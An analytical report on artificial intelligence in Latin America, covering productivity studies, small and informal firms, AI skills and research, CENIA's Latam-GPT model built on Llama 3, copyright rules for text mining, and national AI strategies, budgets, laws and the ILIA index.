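Experiments and studies of AI tools introduced in stages give better evidence of AI's effect on companies' productivity than comparisons of adopters with other companies, because well-run companies are both more productive and more likely to buy new software. They also give better evidence than Jung and Katz's estimates for whole economies, which can't settle the question. Two of the most relevant of these studies took place largely outside rich countries.

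In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines. A software company gave the agents an AI assistant that suggested replies during live chats. The agents received it at different times, so the economists could compare those who had it with similar agents still waiting for it. Agents with the assistant solved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced agents gained the most, while the best agents worked slightly faster but the quality of their work fell slightly.

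For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024), Nicholas Otis and colleagues randomly chose which of 640 small-business owners in Kenya would get an AI adviser on WhatsApp. On average, the adviser had no clear effect on business performance. Owners who had been doing well beforehand improved by about 15%, but those who had been struggling did about 8% worse.

The call centre company had chosen the task and connected the software to it, and the assistant had learned from the best agents' conversations, so a new agent could improve simply by accepting good suggestions. The Kenyan owners had to decide for themselves what to ask, which advice suited their business and how to carry it out. Their experience supports Salazar-Xirinachs's view that companies need management skills and data to turn adoption into productivity. However, the AI adviser in Kenya ran on GPT-4,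 a 2023 model, and current systems may give struggling owners much better advice.

The gains look smaller for companies as a whole. Iñaki Aldasoro, Leonardo Gambacorta and colleagues, in *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (2026), estimated from data on more than 12,000 European firms that AI raised output per worker by about 4%. To separate the effect of AI from that of good management, they based their estimate on how widely similar American companies had adopted AI. Medium-sized and large firms received most of the benefit.

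In the earlier example of 1,000 companies, if 18.4% of workers have an employer that uses AI, that 4% gain would raise output per worker by about 0.7%. The gain across the whole economy would be a few tenths of a percent, because a large share of people work in tiny or informal businesses. A gain this small would so far be hard to distinguish from ordinary year-to-year changes in the region's productivity statistics.

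According to ABC Color's *FMI* (2026), the International Monetary Fund said in October 2026 that AI had not yet played a notable role in Latin America's economy, even though the AI sector accounted for almost a third of the growth in world trade over three years.

### Small firms and informal work

Small firms gain less from AI partly because the time they save doesn't always become output. If AI frees five hours a week for each of a bank's 200 clerks, the bank can handle more customers or hire fewer people. A shopkeeper who saves five hours on paperwork may have no more customers to serve. The extra rest benefits the shopkeeper but doesn't appear in GDP.

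Many informal businesses keep no written accounts, which leaves software with nothing to analyse and makes it hard for them to borrow for equipment or training. Some owners also avoid digital records because the tax office might see them, so they may not want an AI tool that organises their sales.

These businesses still have some use for AI. A market trader without a computer department or accounts can ask a free chatbot to write an advertisement or explain a loan contract. A farmer can photograph a diseased leaf and ask what is wrong with it. Such help could matter a great deal to someone who has never been able to pay a lawyer or an agronomist, though the Kenyan experiment suggests that advice alone may not raise income.

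Registered small firms are better placed to use AI than they may appear, because the region's tax authorities have promoted electronic invoicing. Mexico made electronic invoices compulsory for businesses in 2014, Chile did so for all companies by 2018, and Brazil has used them widely for even longer. Even a small workshop in these countries may therefore have years of sales data in a standard format. A government could let firms send that data securely to a software provider of their choice, which could then use AI to forecast sales or warn of a cash shortage. This would cost far less than subsidising a chatbot subscription for every firm, and owners would not have to work out what to ask a chatbot.

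## Skills, research, data and the regional model Latam-GPT

Software that forecasts a workshop's sales from its invoices needs people who can build and maintain it. The region was already short of AI specialists in 2022, and Soto and colleagues warned in the 2025 edition of ILIA that the gap with the world average had widened since. The region's schools and universities have begun to respond.

### From school to doctorate

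TeleSemana reported that 65% of the countries in ILIA 2026 have at least one research centre specialising in AI, up seven percentage points from the previous edition. The number rose from 11 of 19 countries to 13 of 20. One of the two additional countries may be Trinidad and Tobago, which is new to the index.

All 20 countries now have master's programmes in AI, and 14 have doctorates. Eleven have put AI into their school curricula, compared with six in ILIA's 2025 edition.

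These figures show whether something exists, but not how large or good it is. Brazil's many research groups count the same as a single small centre elsewhere. A ministry can add AI to the curriculum by decree, but it then has to train the teachers. A child who first studies AI at 12 in 2026 won't finish a master's degree until about 2038. The growth in degrees is compatible with Katz's complaint at the launch that universities have not updated their courses, since a new programme can teach old material.

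In the six countries without a doctorate in AI, students who want to do AI research have to go abroad or choose another field. A joint doctorate with supervisors in two countries would be cheaper than six new programmes with a handful of students each.

### How to count people with AI skills

Nobody keeps a register of people who can build AI systems, so researchers rely on indirect evidence such as online profiles and job adverts. LinkedIn produces some of the best-known measures, and four of its employees are named in the acknowledgements of the 2025 index.

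To measure what it calls AI skill penetration, LinkedIn uses members' profiles to identify the 50 most typical skills of each occupation in a country and calculates what share of them are AI skills. It then compares that share with the average for the same occupations elsewhere. For example, if two of the 50 typical skills of a country's data analysts are AI skills, and the average elsewhere is one, its analysts score twice the average.

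The main weakness of the profile data is that people write it themselves. An accountant may list "AI" after a weekend course, while an excellent engineer who finds work through friends may have no profile. A country where many people work for foreign companies will probably look more skilled than it is, because those people have more reason to advertise their skills.

In the 2025 edition, Chile led on human talent with 66.75 points, followed by Uruguay with 58.86 and Costa Rica with 53.62. The regional average was 37.32. Some countries improved on several underlying measures, but their scores still fell because Costa Rica had raised the maximum.

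Job adverts measure demand instead. According to Canal-AR, Argentina has the region's highest share of adverts that ask for AI skills. It also found that the share of professionals with AI engineering skills is far higher in Córdoba than in Buenos Aires, so a national average can hide a strong local industry. But a high share of these adverts can mean either that employers are using AI or that they can't find people who know how to use it. Some employers also ask for AI skills because it is fashionable.

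### Do the specialists leave?

Soto and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the region was losing AI talent faster. Argentina seems to be an exception. Canal-AR reports that the country had a net loss of professionals with AI skills in 2022 but neither a net loss nor a net gain by 2025.

LinkedIn calculates these balances by subtracting departures from arrivals per 10,000 members, so if 30 people with AI skills leave and 20 arrive, the balance is −10. Argentina could have lost its most experienced engineers and gained the same number of beginners, and its balance would still be neutral. The balance also doesn't count remote work. An engineer in Córdoba who works for a company in California hasn't migrated, although the company owns what the engineer builds.

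These balances cover professionals in general, most of whom don't do research. A better way to track researchers is to compare the institutions they list on successive papers.

Some of those who leave come back with skills that would have been hard to learn at home. Omar Florez, a Peruvian researcher, spent more than a decade in Silicon Valley at companies including IBM, Intel and Twitter, and then led the pre-training of Latam-GPT. A government might gain more from one such return than from trying to stop ten graduates from leaving.

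### Women in research and research budgets

Women make up 24.8% of AI researchers in Latin America and the Caribbean, according to TeleSemana's account of ILIA 2026. UNESCO reports that they make up about 45% of the region's researchers in all fields. Something specific to computing must therefore be keeping them out, probably starting with who studies it at university.

Women who do AI research publish more than the average researcher. This might be a selection effect. If women face more obstacles, those who remain may be unusually able or determined, and the next women to enter might not publish as much. But the figure does not support the excuse that hiring more women would lower a university's standards.

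Research funding is short for both men and women. Brazil spends more on research and development than any other country in the index, but only 1.19% of GDP, compared with an OECD average of about 2.7%. These figures cover all research, from vaccines to oil drilling, so they are a poor measure of spending on AI.

Chile spends only around 0.4% of GDP on research, which may help explain the gap Corvalán reported between Chile and the European and Asian comparison countries.

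### DigCompLAC and basic digital skills

Specialists are only a small part of the skilled workforce that ownership of AI would require. Ripani writes in *Marco regional de competencias digitales para América Latina y el Caribe (DigCompLAC)* that more than 70% of the region's people lack basic digital skills. About 80% use the internet, so if both figures are right, at least half of the population is online without those skills.

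DigCompLAC is a shared description of what a digitally competent person can do. ECLAC's catalogue *Desarrollo Productivo y Empresarial* (CEPAL, 2026) dates it to June 2026. María Florencia Ripani, a consultant, wrote it for ECLAC with European Union funding, after two surveys and workshops in Montevideo and Santiago that involved 19 countries.

The framework has 21 competences in five areas:

- information and data
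- communication and collaboration
- creating content
- safety, well-being and responsible use
- identifying and solving problems

Ripani treats AI as part of all 21 competences instead of adding a separate one, arguing that it changes how people apply each of them. For example, searching for information now includes checking whether a chatbot has invented the answer. This approach is sensible because a separate AI course would soon be out of date and most people will encounter AI inside ordinary programs.

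Ripani took the structure from DigComp 2.2, the European Union's framework, and added a "pre-basic" level below its lowest one. A course for market traders who have only ever used a phone for voice messages needs this level to record progress that is too basic for the European scale.

The explanations of AI need more work. The glossary gives ChatGPT and Gemini as examples of "narrow" AI, designed for one task or a very limited set. But the next entry correctly puts generative AI, which produces text and images, among general-purpose systems that can do a wide variety of tasks.

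A shared framework could let an employer in Colombia understand a certificate from Peru. However, Ripani notes that the framework's competences are not learning outcomes, so ministries would have to write their own objectives, lessons and tests.

Soto and colleagues describe *Hazlo con IA* ("Do it with AI"), a free online programme that teaches adults in Chile to use AI. CENIA runs it with an arm of SOFOFA, the country's industrial federation, and with support from Google's philanthropic arm. The programme set out to train 68,000 small-business workers and public employees by June 2026. Participants assess their own skills, then get a training plan of seven to ten hours. Everyone learns basic digital skills and how to write instructions for a chatbot and use it safely, before moving on to subjects such as marketing.

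That is enough time to learn to write a decent letter with AI and keep clients' data out of it, but not to reorganise a firm. The target was also less than 1% of Chile's workforce. The programme's backers say generative AI could speed up work worth about 12% of GDP, but this estimate assumes that every worker in the country uses it and puts the time saved into something equally valuable.

A trial at CORFO, Chile's economic development agency, was more convincing because it began with a particular staff task, checking whether grant applications were eligible. A prototype checked 295 projects within minutes for contradictions between their summaries and planned activities. In another round, it compared 120 new applications with 4,000 old ones in a few hours to find duplicates. Staff then spent their time on the difficult cases.

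### How CENIA built Latam-GPT

Latam-GPT is the region's main attempt to build its own AI model. CENIA began the project in October 2023 to create an open model that governments, universities and companies could adapt. Álvaro Soto compares it to an engine that others can build different cars around.

By 2025, more than 40 institutions and individuals in 12 countries had signed agreements to take part, according to Soto and colleagues. They included Mexican research centres, the council of Chilean university rectors and digital-rights groups in Uruguay and Argentina. Chile's science ministry and CAF, a regional development bank, had joined at the start. Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Chile's Data Observatory Foundation supplied technical help.

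The partners mainly contributed text. CENIA hoped for 100 gigabytes and received more than 900, much of it from archives and libraries whose contents aren't on the public web. The text came to about 200 billion tokens, which the project equates to 1.3 million 300-page books. A data team removed duplicates and personal details and sorted the documents by country and subject.

Soto and colleagues contrast this with the mass copying of websites behind many other models. The contrast is only partly fair, because the collection also included web text. With that and other collaborators' data, it reached 4.5 trillion tokens, of which the partners' text made up about 4%. But the first version was to train on only around 300 billion tokens, so the partners could have supplied up to two thirds of its training text. Its main languages were Spanish, Portuguese and English, and CENIA also hoped to include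 indigenous languages.

### What CENIA made and what it adapted

CENIA's collection was new, but Reuters reported in June 2025 that Latam-GPT was based on Llama 3, a family of models that Meta lets others download. The model has 70 billion parameters, the same number as one of the Llama 3 models.

Adapting a model in this way is called continued pre-training. Engineers keep training the finished model on their own documents. The model gradually picks up new facts and expressions while keeping most of its general ability. If the new documents are too narrow, it can lose some of what it learned earlier, so engineers usually mix in some general text.

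The project's budget supports Reuters' account. By the rule of thumb for training, the first version would need:

- 6 × 70 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens ≈ 1.3 × 10²³ calculations
- about 88,000 hours of work for one chip, at 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second
- roughly US$260,000, if a chip costs US$3 an hour to rent

Meta trained its 70-billion-parameter model on about 15 trillion tokens, 50 times the 300 billion used for Latam-GPT. Training on that many would cost around US$13 million at the same rate. Soto and colleagues put the total investment in Latam-GPT, including staff, at close to US$3 million. CENIA could have trained a new model of the same size on the 300 billion tokens alone, but that is only about four tokens per parameter, and a common guideline for efficient training is 20. The result would have been much weaker than Llama.

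Adapting an existing model was therefore the right decision, but it limits the claim that Latam-GPT is Latin America's own. If the model started from Llama 3 and was then trained on 300 billion more tokens, Meta chose about 98% of its training text. CENIA contributed the regional collection, the further training and a test of local knowledge.

Much of the hardware was foreign too. CENIA trained the model on Nvidia H200 chips through AWS, and did part of the work in smaller centres in Santiago and on servers in the United States. The University of Tarapacá, in northern Chile, was installing similar chips for future versions. The region already had more GPUs than the training required, though they were mostly in Brazil.

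### Release, use and testing

Chile's then president, Gabriel Boric, launched Latam-GPT in Santiago on 10 February 2026. Press reports put its development budget at US$550,000, mostly from CAF and CENIA. Salaries or donated computing may explain the difference from the US$3 million, and the smaller budget would have been enough for the training calculated above.

Latam-GPT was meant as a base for other people's products, so counting only its direct users would miss much of its use. The projects under way before the launch included a translator, a version specialised in regional culture and tools for municipal paperwork and public purchasing. Chile's government laboratory had identified 15 public projects that used the model "directly or indirectly", a broad category that could include projects with little connection to it. At the time of the launch, the Chilean company Digevo planned to use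 the model for customer service.

A large city hall could run the model. At 16 bits per parameter, it takes up 140 gigabytes of memory, but engineers can compress it to about 35, which fits on one data-centre GPU. However, the city could run other downloadable models on the same machine, so Latam-GPT has to be better than them at some tasks to be worth choosing.

CENIA is focusing on local knowledge, and Soto wants the model to respond to questions about Latin America with "This is my specialty. Ask me here." To measure that knowledge, Marcelo Mendoza's team at CENIA chose reliable texts about subjects such as food, literature and festivals, and wrote questions whose answers appear in them. One question is which language the Mapuche people speak (Mapudungun).

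This method makes the answers easy to verify, but the example is too easy because almost any general model can answer it. A useful test would cover facts that are common knowledge in one province but rarely mentioned elsewhere.

Latam-GPT would also have an advantage on test questions based on texts in its training collection, and high scores on them would be weak evidence of what else it knows. CENIA should reserve some texts for testing and keep them out of training. It should compare the model with the original Llama to measure what CENIA's work added, and with the best current models to judge whether anyone should use Latam-GPT. Soto and colleagues wrote their account before the release and gave no scores.

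### Copyright and the limits of agreements

CENIA had to ask for text partly because of copyright. To train a model, engineers copy, clean and store works, and copyright law normally requires permission for copying even if no human reads the copy. Lawyers call this automated copying and analysis "text and data mining".

Most countries in the region have no specific rule for text and data mining. Their laws generally list the uses that need no permission, such as quotation, so developers can't be sure whether mining fits any of them. Patricia Díaz, the lawyer who heads the Uruguayan group Datysoc and advised the project, calls this uncertainty one of its main challenges. According to TeleSemana, ILIA 2026 also says that the lack of rules limits local training and makes it more expensive, and that the agreements gave Latam-GPT access to text but restricted its scale.

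Forty agreements produced 200 billion tokens, an average of five billion each. At that rate, CENIA would need about 3,000 agreements to match the 15 trillion tokens that Meta used.

The agreements did not remove the uncertainty, because much of the web text in the wider collection is probably under copyright as well. Latam-GPT also inherits a problem from Llama, the model it is built on. In a US lawsuit by authors, court documents showed that Meta had downloaded pirated books to train its models. The judge ruled for Meta in 2025, mainly because those authors had not shown that Meta harmed the market for their books.

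### The European exception

The clearest alternative is the European Union's 2019 copyright directive, which has two exceptions for text and data mining. Both require lawful access to the works.

The first lets research organisations and cultural institutions such as libraries copy works for scientific research, and a publisher can't use a contract to stop them. The second is for anybody, including companies, but rights holders can opt out. For works online, they have to do so in a machine-readable form.

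A German case shows how the research exception works. LAION, a non-profit, assembled links to billions of images, with descriptions, for AI training. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued because LAION had copied one of his pictures to check it against its description. In 2024 a Hamburg court ruled that the exception covered the copy, even though companies could later use the collection.

In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for musicians. OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics and could reproduce them, and the court held that the mining exceptions did not cover this.

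A similar law in Chile would probably let CENIA mine every book and newspaper it could lawfully read, without 3,000 negotiations. It would not let CENIA publish them, because the European exceptions allow copying for analysis but not sharing the copies. CENIA wants to open its collection to researchers, public bodies and non-profit organisations, so it would still need permission to share any protected works.

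### What authors and publishers say against an exception

Authors and publishers object first to the lack of consent. A novelist may be happy for people to read their book but not for a company to use it in a product that writes novels. That product may compete with the novelist, or with the translator and illustrator.

They also point out that a market for this use already exists, so an exception would give away something that buyers are willing to pay for. In 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered authors a deal in which an AI company would pay US$5,000 to use each title for three years, split equally between author and publisher. The Latam-GPT project could not have paid such prices. If it had spent its entire US$3 million on the equivalent of 1.3 million books, each would have earned US$2.31.

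They consider an opt-out a poor substitute for consent. A small publisher in Quito may not know how to write one, and an opt-out doesn't help if another website has copied the book. Once a model has learned from a work, it is very difficult to remove the work's influence.

The strongest objection in Latin America is that a copyright exception meant for CENIA could also help the foreign companies on which ECLAC wants the region to depend less. But copyright law applies country by country, and those companies can train in places with more permissive rules, as Meta did. Having no exception therefore holds back a university in Lima and does little to protect a Peruvian author from a model trained in California.

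The best compromise is a copyright exception for non-profit research, with licences for commercial developers. ILIA 2026 comes close to this by proposing rules that meet the needs of research, and Brazil's Senate approved a similar distinction in its AI bill in December 2024. Lawmakers would have to decide what happens when a company turns a university's model into a product. They could require the company to pay at that point, though it would be hard to trace how much value each work contributed.

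Governments can help all developers, without taking anything from authors, by publishing more of their own documents, such as laws, court rulings and parliamentary debates, which copyright often doesn't cover. In ILIA's 2025 edition, 15 of 19 countries scored below 50 for data availability.

### Is a regional model worth building?

General models already write fluent Spanish and Portuguese, so a regional model needs some other advantage. The best evidence for one comes from a Brazilian paper, *Sabiá* (2023), in which Ramon Pires and colleagues continued training Meta's first LLaMA models on Portuguese text, using 3% or less of the computing used to train the originals. On 14 sets of tests in Portuguese, their best model did about as well as GPT-3.5, the model then behind the free version of ChatGPT. Most of the improvement came from knowing more about Brazil rather than from better Portuguese.

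That is encouraging for Latam-GPT, which uses the same approach. But the original LLaMA was trained on little Portuguese text and contained little information about Brazil. General models now cover both far better, so the same extra training should add less. A model based on Llama 3 also keeps that 2024 model's weaknesses in reasoning and programming, however much regional knowledge it gains.

A program can also give a general model local knowledge along with the user's question. If someone asks about building permits, for example, the program can find the municipality's current rules and include them. This usually works better than relying on rules the model has memorised, which go out of date. The same method makes CENIA's collection useful even to people who never run Latam-GPT.

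The case for regional work is stronger for indigenous languages than for Spanish. *BLEnD* (2024), by Junho Myung and colleagues, tested models on questions about everyday life in 16 countries and regions. GPT-4's accuracy varied by up to 57 percentage points between cultures, and models did worst on cultures with little text online. Many indigenous peoples have very little, while Spanish-speaking countries have plenty.

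In *AmericasNLI* (2022), Abteen Ebrahimi and colleagues tested a multilingual model on ten indigenous languages of the Americas. They gave it two sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Guessing would be right a third of the time. The model scored 38.5% without special training, 43.9% after continued pre-training on text in those languages, and 49.1% after training on machine-translated examples of the task, which were often badly translated. The model was small and is now old, but it is instructive that the translated examples helped more than the additional text.

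Large companies may support some of these languages. Google Translate added Quechua, Guaraní and Aymara in 2022, and each has well over a million speakers. A language such as Rapa Nui, with a few thousand speakers at most, offers a company almost no revenue. Public money can add the most for languages like this, by funding work that nobody else will do. CENIA has worked on a translator for Rapa Nui. Recordings may be more useful than books, since many of these languages have a mainly oral tradition, and the communities should decide who may use the recordings.

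Singapore's experience suggests how to continue. AI Singapore, a national programme, trained the first versions of SEA-LION, its model for South-East Asian languages, from scratch. For later versions it adapted models from Meta and Google, because those models were improving faster than it could afford to improve its own.

CENIA could do the same and move its collection to a better base model every year or so, for a few hundred thousand dollars in computing. It should also offer part of its test to every developer, including foreign ones, since most Latin Americans will probably keep using their models. The engineers who do this work will be able to advise ministries on which model to buy, a skill that is scarcer in the region than models.

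## National strategies, budgets and AI laws

Most of the region's national AI strategies have no explicit budget. ILIA 2026 found that 17 of its 20 countries have a strategy in force or in development and 15 have an institution formally in charge of AI, the Jamaica Gleaner reported. Only Brazil and Colombia have explicitly allocated money to their strategies.

Some of the 15 countries are still writing their strategies and may add a budget later. TeleSemana overlooked this when it reported that 85% of the countries already have strategies.

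### From a goal to a result

A national AI strategy is a government document, usually covering five to ten years, that sets out a country's goals for AI and what each public body should do to meet them. Most strategies cover infrastructure, skills, research, use by companies and government, and rules.

If a strategy promises that AI will help public clinics detect tuberculosis earlier, the clinics will need digital X-ray machines, software that reads the images, staff who know when to doubt the software, and money to treat the extra patients they find. Each of these needs an official in charge, a deadline and a line in the annual budget. After a few years, the health ministry should check whether clinics diagnose the disease earlier than before. If it only counts the clinics that have the software, it could report success even if nobody uses the machines.

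Without new money, the ministry would have to pay for all this out of its budget for nurses or vaccines, and it would have good reason to refuse. A strategy without a budget can still do some good, for example by settling which ministry is in charge or stopping two agencies from buying the same system.

### What counts as an explicit budget

ILIA's budget test is easy to pass. In the 2025 edition, Soto and colleagues gave a strategy 0 points if it mentioned no budget, 50 if it mentioned one and 100 if it stated an amount. They did not consider how large the amount was or whether anyone had spent it. If the team used a similar test in 2026, it is surprising that so few countries passed.

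However, the test covers only the strategy. A country that fails it may still spend a good deal on AI through university grants, hospital budgets or a science agency, without adding up the total.

### Brazil's plan

Brazil's government presented its AI plan in July 2024. The plan provides for about R$23 billion (roughly US$4 billion) between 2024 and 2028.

| Spending line | R$ billion | Share of total |
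|---|---|---|
| Innovation in companies | 13.79 | 59.9% |
| Infrastructure and AI development | 5.79 | 25.1% |
| Public services | 1.76 | 7.6% |
| Education and training | 1.15 | 5.0% |
| Projects with immediate impact | 0.44 | 1.9% |
| Regulation and governance | 0.10 | 0.4% |

Brazil is right to put companies first, given how few of the region's firms use AI. But loans from the national science and technology fund make up about R$12.7 billion, or 55%, of the plan's total. Such loans help companies that already know what they want to build much more than small manufacturers that aren't sure what AI could do for them. Because borrowers must repay the loans, the total also overstates what the plan will cost taxpayers. The ordinary federal budget and grants from the same fund supply about R$8.5 billion.

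The most ambitious goal of Brazil's plan is to own one of the world's five most powerful supercomputers. The 4,000 H100 chips that R$1 billion might buy would reach at most 268,000 teraflops at 64-bit precision. The fifth-placed machine on the Top500, the standard ranking of supercomputers, reached 561,000 in November 2025. Brazil would need more than twice as many chips to match it, and the score needed for fifth place will probably have risen by the time they are installed.

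How much of the R$23 billion Brazil has spent depends on what counts as spending. Its budget records distinguish between money that Congress has authorised, money that a ministry has committed to a contract and money that it has paid. Public lenders likewise approve a loan before they pay it out. Ministers can therefore make progress look greater by quoting the largest figure. Progress on the supercomputer is easier to check. Brazil was still planning it in 2026, two years after launching the programme.

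### Colombia's plan

Colombia's plan is far smaller. In February 2025 the country's council for economic and social policy, a group of ministers led by the president, approved a national AI policy worth 479 billion pesos (about US$116 million) until 2030. It has 106 actions under six headings:

- ethics and governance
- data and infrastructure
- research and innovation
- skills
- reducing risks
- use of AI

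The average action gets about US$1.1 million over six years. The whole policy costs little more than half as much as Brazil's planned supercomputer.

Brazil's plan comes to about US$19 per person and Colombia's to just over US$2, yet both would get the maximum score on ILIA's 2025 budget test. TeleSemana reported that both budgets are far below those of the world's leading economies. Canada, for example, announced C$2.4 billion for AI in April 2024, or about US$43 per person.

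Approving the policy did not release the money. Each ministry must fund its share from its own annual budget, and a new president took office in August 2026. Later that month, the Semana opinion article *Colombia tiene documentos sobre IA, lo que no tiene es una política* (2026) argued in its headline that Colombia has documents about AI but no policy, and called for scrutiny of the country's technology decisions.

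The title of Arias Rivera's (2026) analysis, *Qué debe aprender Colombia de Brasil en materia de soberanía tecnológica*, presents Brazil as an example for Colombia in technological sovereignty. Colombia can't match Brazil's spending, but it could answer much of Semana's complaint at almost no cost by choosing the ten most useful of its own 106 actions, funding them properly and publishing what it spends on each one every year.

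### Chile and Jamaica

Chile leads ILIA, although its strategy has no explicit AI budget. It adopted a national AI policy in 2021 and updated it in 2024. The policy has three parts: enabling factors, development and adoption, and governance and ethics. ILIA's three dimensions are almost the same, which suggests that Chile influenced the index.

Chile funds AI through the ordinary budgets of its public bodies. For example, the national research agency supports CENIA, and the economic development agency ran its own trial of AI for checking grant applications. This works in a country whose agencies have steady funding and staff who stay when governments change. But the spending is hard to add up, so a finance minister could cut it in several places without anyone noticing that the country's AI policy had shrunk.

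Jamaica is at a much earlier stage. In 2023 its government appointed a national AI task force, which later made recommendations for a policy. In October 2025, Hurricane Melissa caused damage that the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank estimated at US$8.8 billion, or 41% of the country's GDP.

A large separate fund for AI would be hard to justify after that. Jamaica would do better to use AI in work it has to do anyway, such as finding damaged roofs in aerial photographs or sorting aid applications. A country of 2.8 million people also has few officials to spare, so a short list of projects would be more useful than a long strategy.

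### Where AI laws stand

A strategy mainly guides public bodies, while a law can bind companies and give people rights they can defend in court. Peru passed the region's first general AI law in 2023. More detailed bills in Brazil and Chile were still pending in their congresses at the end of 2025.

| Country | Text | Who enforces it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peru | Law of 2023 and regulation of 2025 | Digital government secretariat in the prime minister's office | In force, with duties phased in by sector |
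| El Salvador | AI promotion law of 2025 | National AI agency | In force |
| Brazil | Bill of 2023 | Group of regulators led by the data protection authority | Approved by the Senate in December 2024; in the Chamber of Deputies at the end of 2025 |
| Chile | Bill of 2024 | Data protection agency | Approved by the Chamber of Deputies in 2025; in the Senate at the end of 2025 |

Peru's 2023 AI law mostly declares that the state should promote AI. The 2025 regulation, which took effect in January 2026, added most of the duties. It prohibits uses such as manipulating people into harmful decisions, and it requires human supervision and clear notice for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit. Companies have between one and four years to comply, depending on their sector, with the earliest deadlines for health, education and finance.

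The secretariat that supervises the rules also promotes AI within the government, so it has some reason to overlook problems in projects it has encouraged. The regulation also has no fines of its own, so the secretariat has to refer violations to bodies, such as the data protection authority, that can punish them under other laws.

El Salvador's 2025 AI law aims to attract developers rather than restrain them. It created a national AI agency and offers legal protection to developers who register. Although the country legislated early, it is not among the leaders in the Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index (ILIA).

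**Brazil.** The Senate's version of the AI bill sorts systems by risk, as the European Union's AI Act does. It would prohibit some uses, such as government scoring of citizens by their social behaviour. Developers and users of high-risk systems would have to assess the possible harm and keep people in charge. Anyone affected by a high-risk system's decision could ask for an explanation, contest the decision and have a human review it. Fines could reach R$50 million (about US$9 million) or 2% of a company's revenue in Brazil for each violation. The bill also covers copyright.

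Brazil's data protection law already gives people a weaker version of the right to review. They can ask a company to review a decision that a computer made alone, such as refusing a loan. In 2019 the president vetoed a clause that would have required a person to do the review, so the company can legally use another program to do it.

**Chile.** The government's bill also has four risk levels, but companies would classify their own systems. This saves the state much work, though companies have a reason to choose a lower level. Enforcement would fall to a new data protection agency, under a law that was due to take effect on 1 December 2026. An agency still hiring staff and writing its first procedures would be slow to check companies' classifications.

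**Colombia.** The government sent Congress a general AI bill in July 2025. In the same month, a narrower law came into force that increases the penalty for using AI to impersonate someone. Police and judges can apply a law like this without a new agency, because impersonation was already a crime.

### Does ILIA reward rules or their enforcement?

Most of ILIA's points for strategies and laws go to countries that have them, whether or not they carry them out. Soto and colleagues describe how the 2025 edition awarded the points:

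| Measure | What earned the full 100 points |
|---|---|
| Existence of a strategy | Officially adopting one |
| Age of the strategy | Adopting it in 2024 or 2025 |
| Authority behind it | The presidency drew it up |
| Update | Already updated, or an update planned for a set date |
| Gender | Includes a gender perspective |
| Sustainability | Includes sustainability |
| Budget | States an amount |
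| Action plan | Mentions a plan or roadmap |
| AI legislation | Has a legal initiative, whatever its content |
| Data protection law | A specific law in force |
| Data protection authority | Covers all sectors |

ECLAC collected information on strategies from official documents and a survey of government contacts, who then confirmed the information. Although these contacts are a good source for a strategy's date, they would be a poor source for judging whether it worked.

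A made-up example shows how much the scores can differ from results. Country A's presidency publishes a strategy in 2025 that meets all eight conditions for strategies in the table, so the country scores 100, even though it then spends nothing. Country B's ministry adopted a strategy in 2020 with a budget and an action plan, and carried it out in full. But the strategy doesn't mention gender or sustainability, and nobody has updated it. Country B scores 100 for existence, 33.3 for age, 66.7 for authority, 100 each for the budget and action plan, and zero for the other three conditions, which gives it an average of 50.

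If those eight measures make up the whole AI strategy indicator, which is 6.25% of the total score, Country A gains 3.1 points on Country B, slightly more than Chile's 3.0-point lead over Brazil in 2026.

The points for a strategy's age are the hardest to defend. A recent strategy is more likely to deal with generative AI, but strategies already earn separate points for being updated. A government that writes a new strategy can therefore score higher than one that has carried out an old one. This is a poor incentive in a region where, as speakers said at the October launch, strategies need to outlast governments.

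AI laws affect the score much less. A country with no bill loses less than a point, and Chile, Brazil and Uruguay led the index in 2025 without a general AI law in force. Where a country has several bills, the team uses the one that the executive supports, or the most advanced one if the executive supports none. A law's content doesn't affect the score, so El Salvador's law, which aims to attract developers, can earn as many points as one that aims to protect people from them.

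A country could lose points for data protection by trying to improve its rules, because the team counted a law as fully in force only if no bill to replace it was pending. Costa Rica, for example, has a data protection law, but the team based its score on a bill to modernise it.

Some governance measures cover what happens in practice. The cybersecurity indicator, for example, uses a global index based partly on whether a country has active teams to respond to attacks. According to ILIA's website, 18 of 19 countries scored above 60 in 2025 for laws on cybercrime and critical infrastructure, but most lack the institutions and specialists to deal with attacks. The website also warns against "symbolic compliance" with global commitments on AI.

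The measure of green data centres is even stricter. A centre with a leading certificate counts as 1 and a centre with a lesser certificate counts as 0.5, while a company's own promises don't count. If a country has ten centres, two with leading certificates and one with a lesser certificate, its share is (2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5) / 10 = 25%. The team then multiplies the share by 1, 0.5 or 0.1, depending on how mature the country's data-centre industry is, so that a country can't get a top score with just one certified centre.

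ILIA could score budgets the same way. A strategy might earn 25 points for stating an amount, 50 when the legislature approves the money, 75 when ministries have spent most of it, and 100 when an independent audit confirms the results. For laws, the team could count the regulator's technical staff, investigations and final decisions. Small countries would find these figures harder to collect, but readers would learn far more from them than from the date on a strategy.

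### Should rules wait for industrial capacity?

In November 2026, ECLAC warned that regulating AI without building infrastructure or promoting talent will deepen the region's gaps, according to TeleSemana. The cost of compliance is one reason to expect this. If assessing an AI system's risks costs US$20,000, that is 10% of the revenue of a start-up that earns US$200,000 a year, but only 0.01% of the revenue of a company that earns US$200 million. The large company may well be foreign, so a law meant to restrain it could protect it from local competitors.

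A regulator also needs specialists who can, for example, test whether a hiring program discriminates against women. They have to obtain the right data, run the program on it and defend their conclusions against the company's experts. The region is short of such people, and private employers pay them more. Even the European Union has struggled with this kind of regulation. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing many of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were not ready.

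The opposing argument is that people need protection from AI whether or not their country can build it. Soto and colleagues searched databases of public-sector systems that use AI or automate decisions, and found 117 projects in Chile, 113 in Colombia and 119 in Mexico. Some may handle tasks no more sensitive than sorting emails, but governments also use such systems in policing and welfare, where a mistake can leave someone without their freedom or income.

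In Buenos Aires in 2019, police arrested Guillermo Ibarrola after a facial recognition system matched him to a list of wanted people. The list gave the wrong identity number for a suspect with the same name, and police held Ibarrola for six days. In 2022 a judge suspended the system. The city had requested biometric data on millions of people, although only about 40,000 were on the wanted list. The constitution and existing privacy rules were enough for the court to stop this without an AI law.

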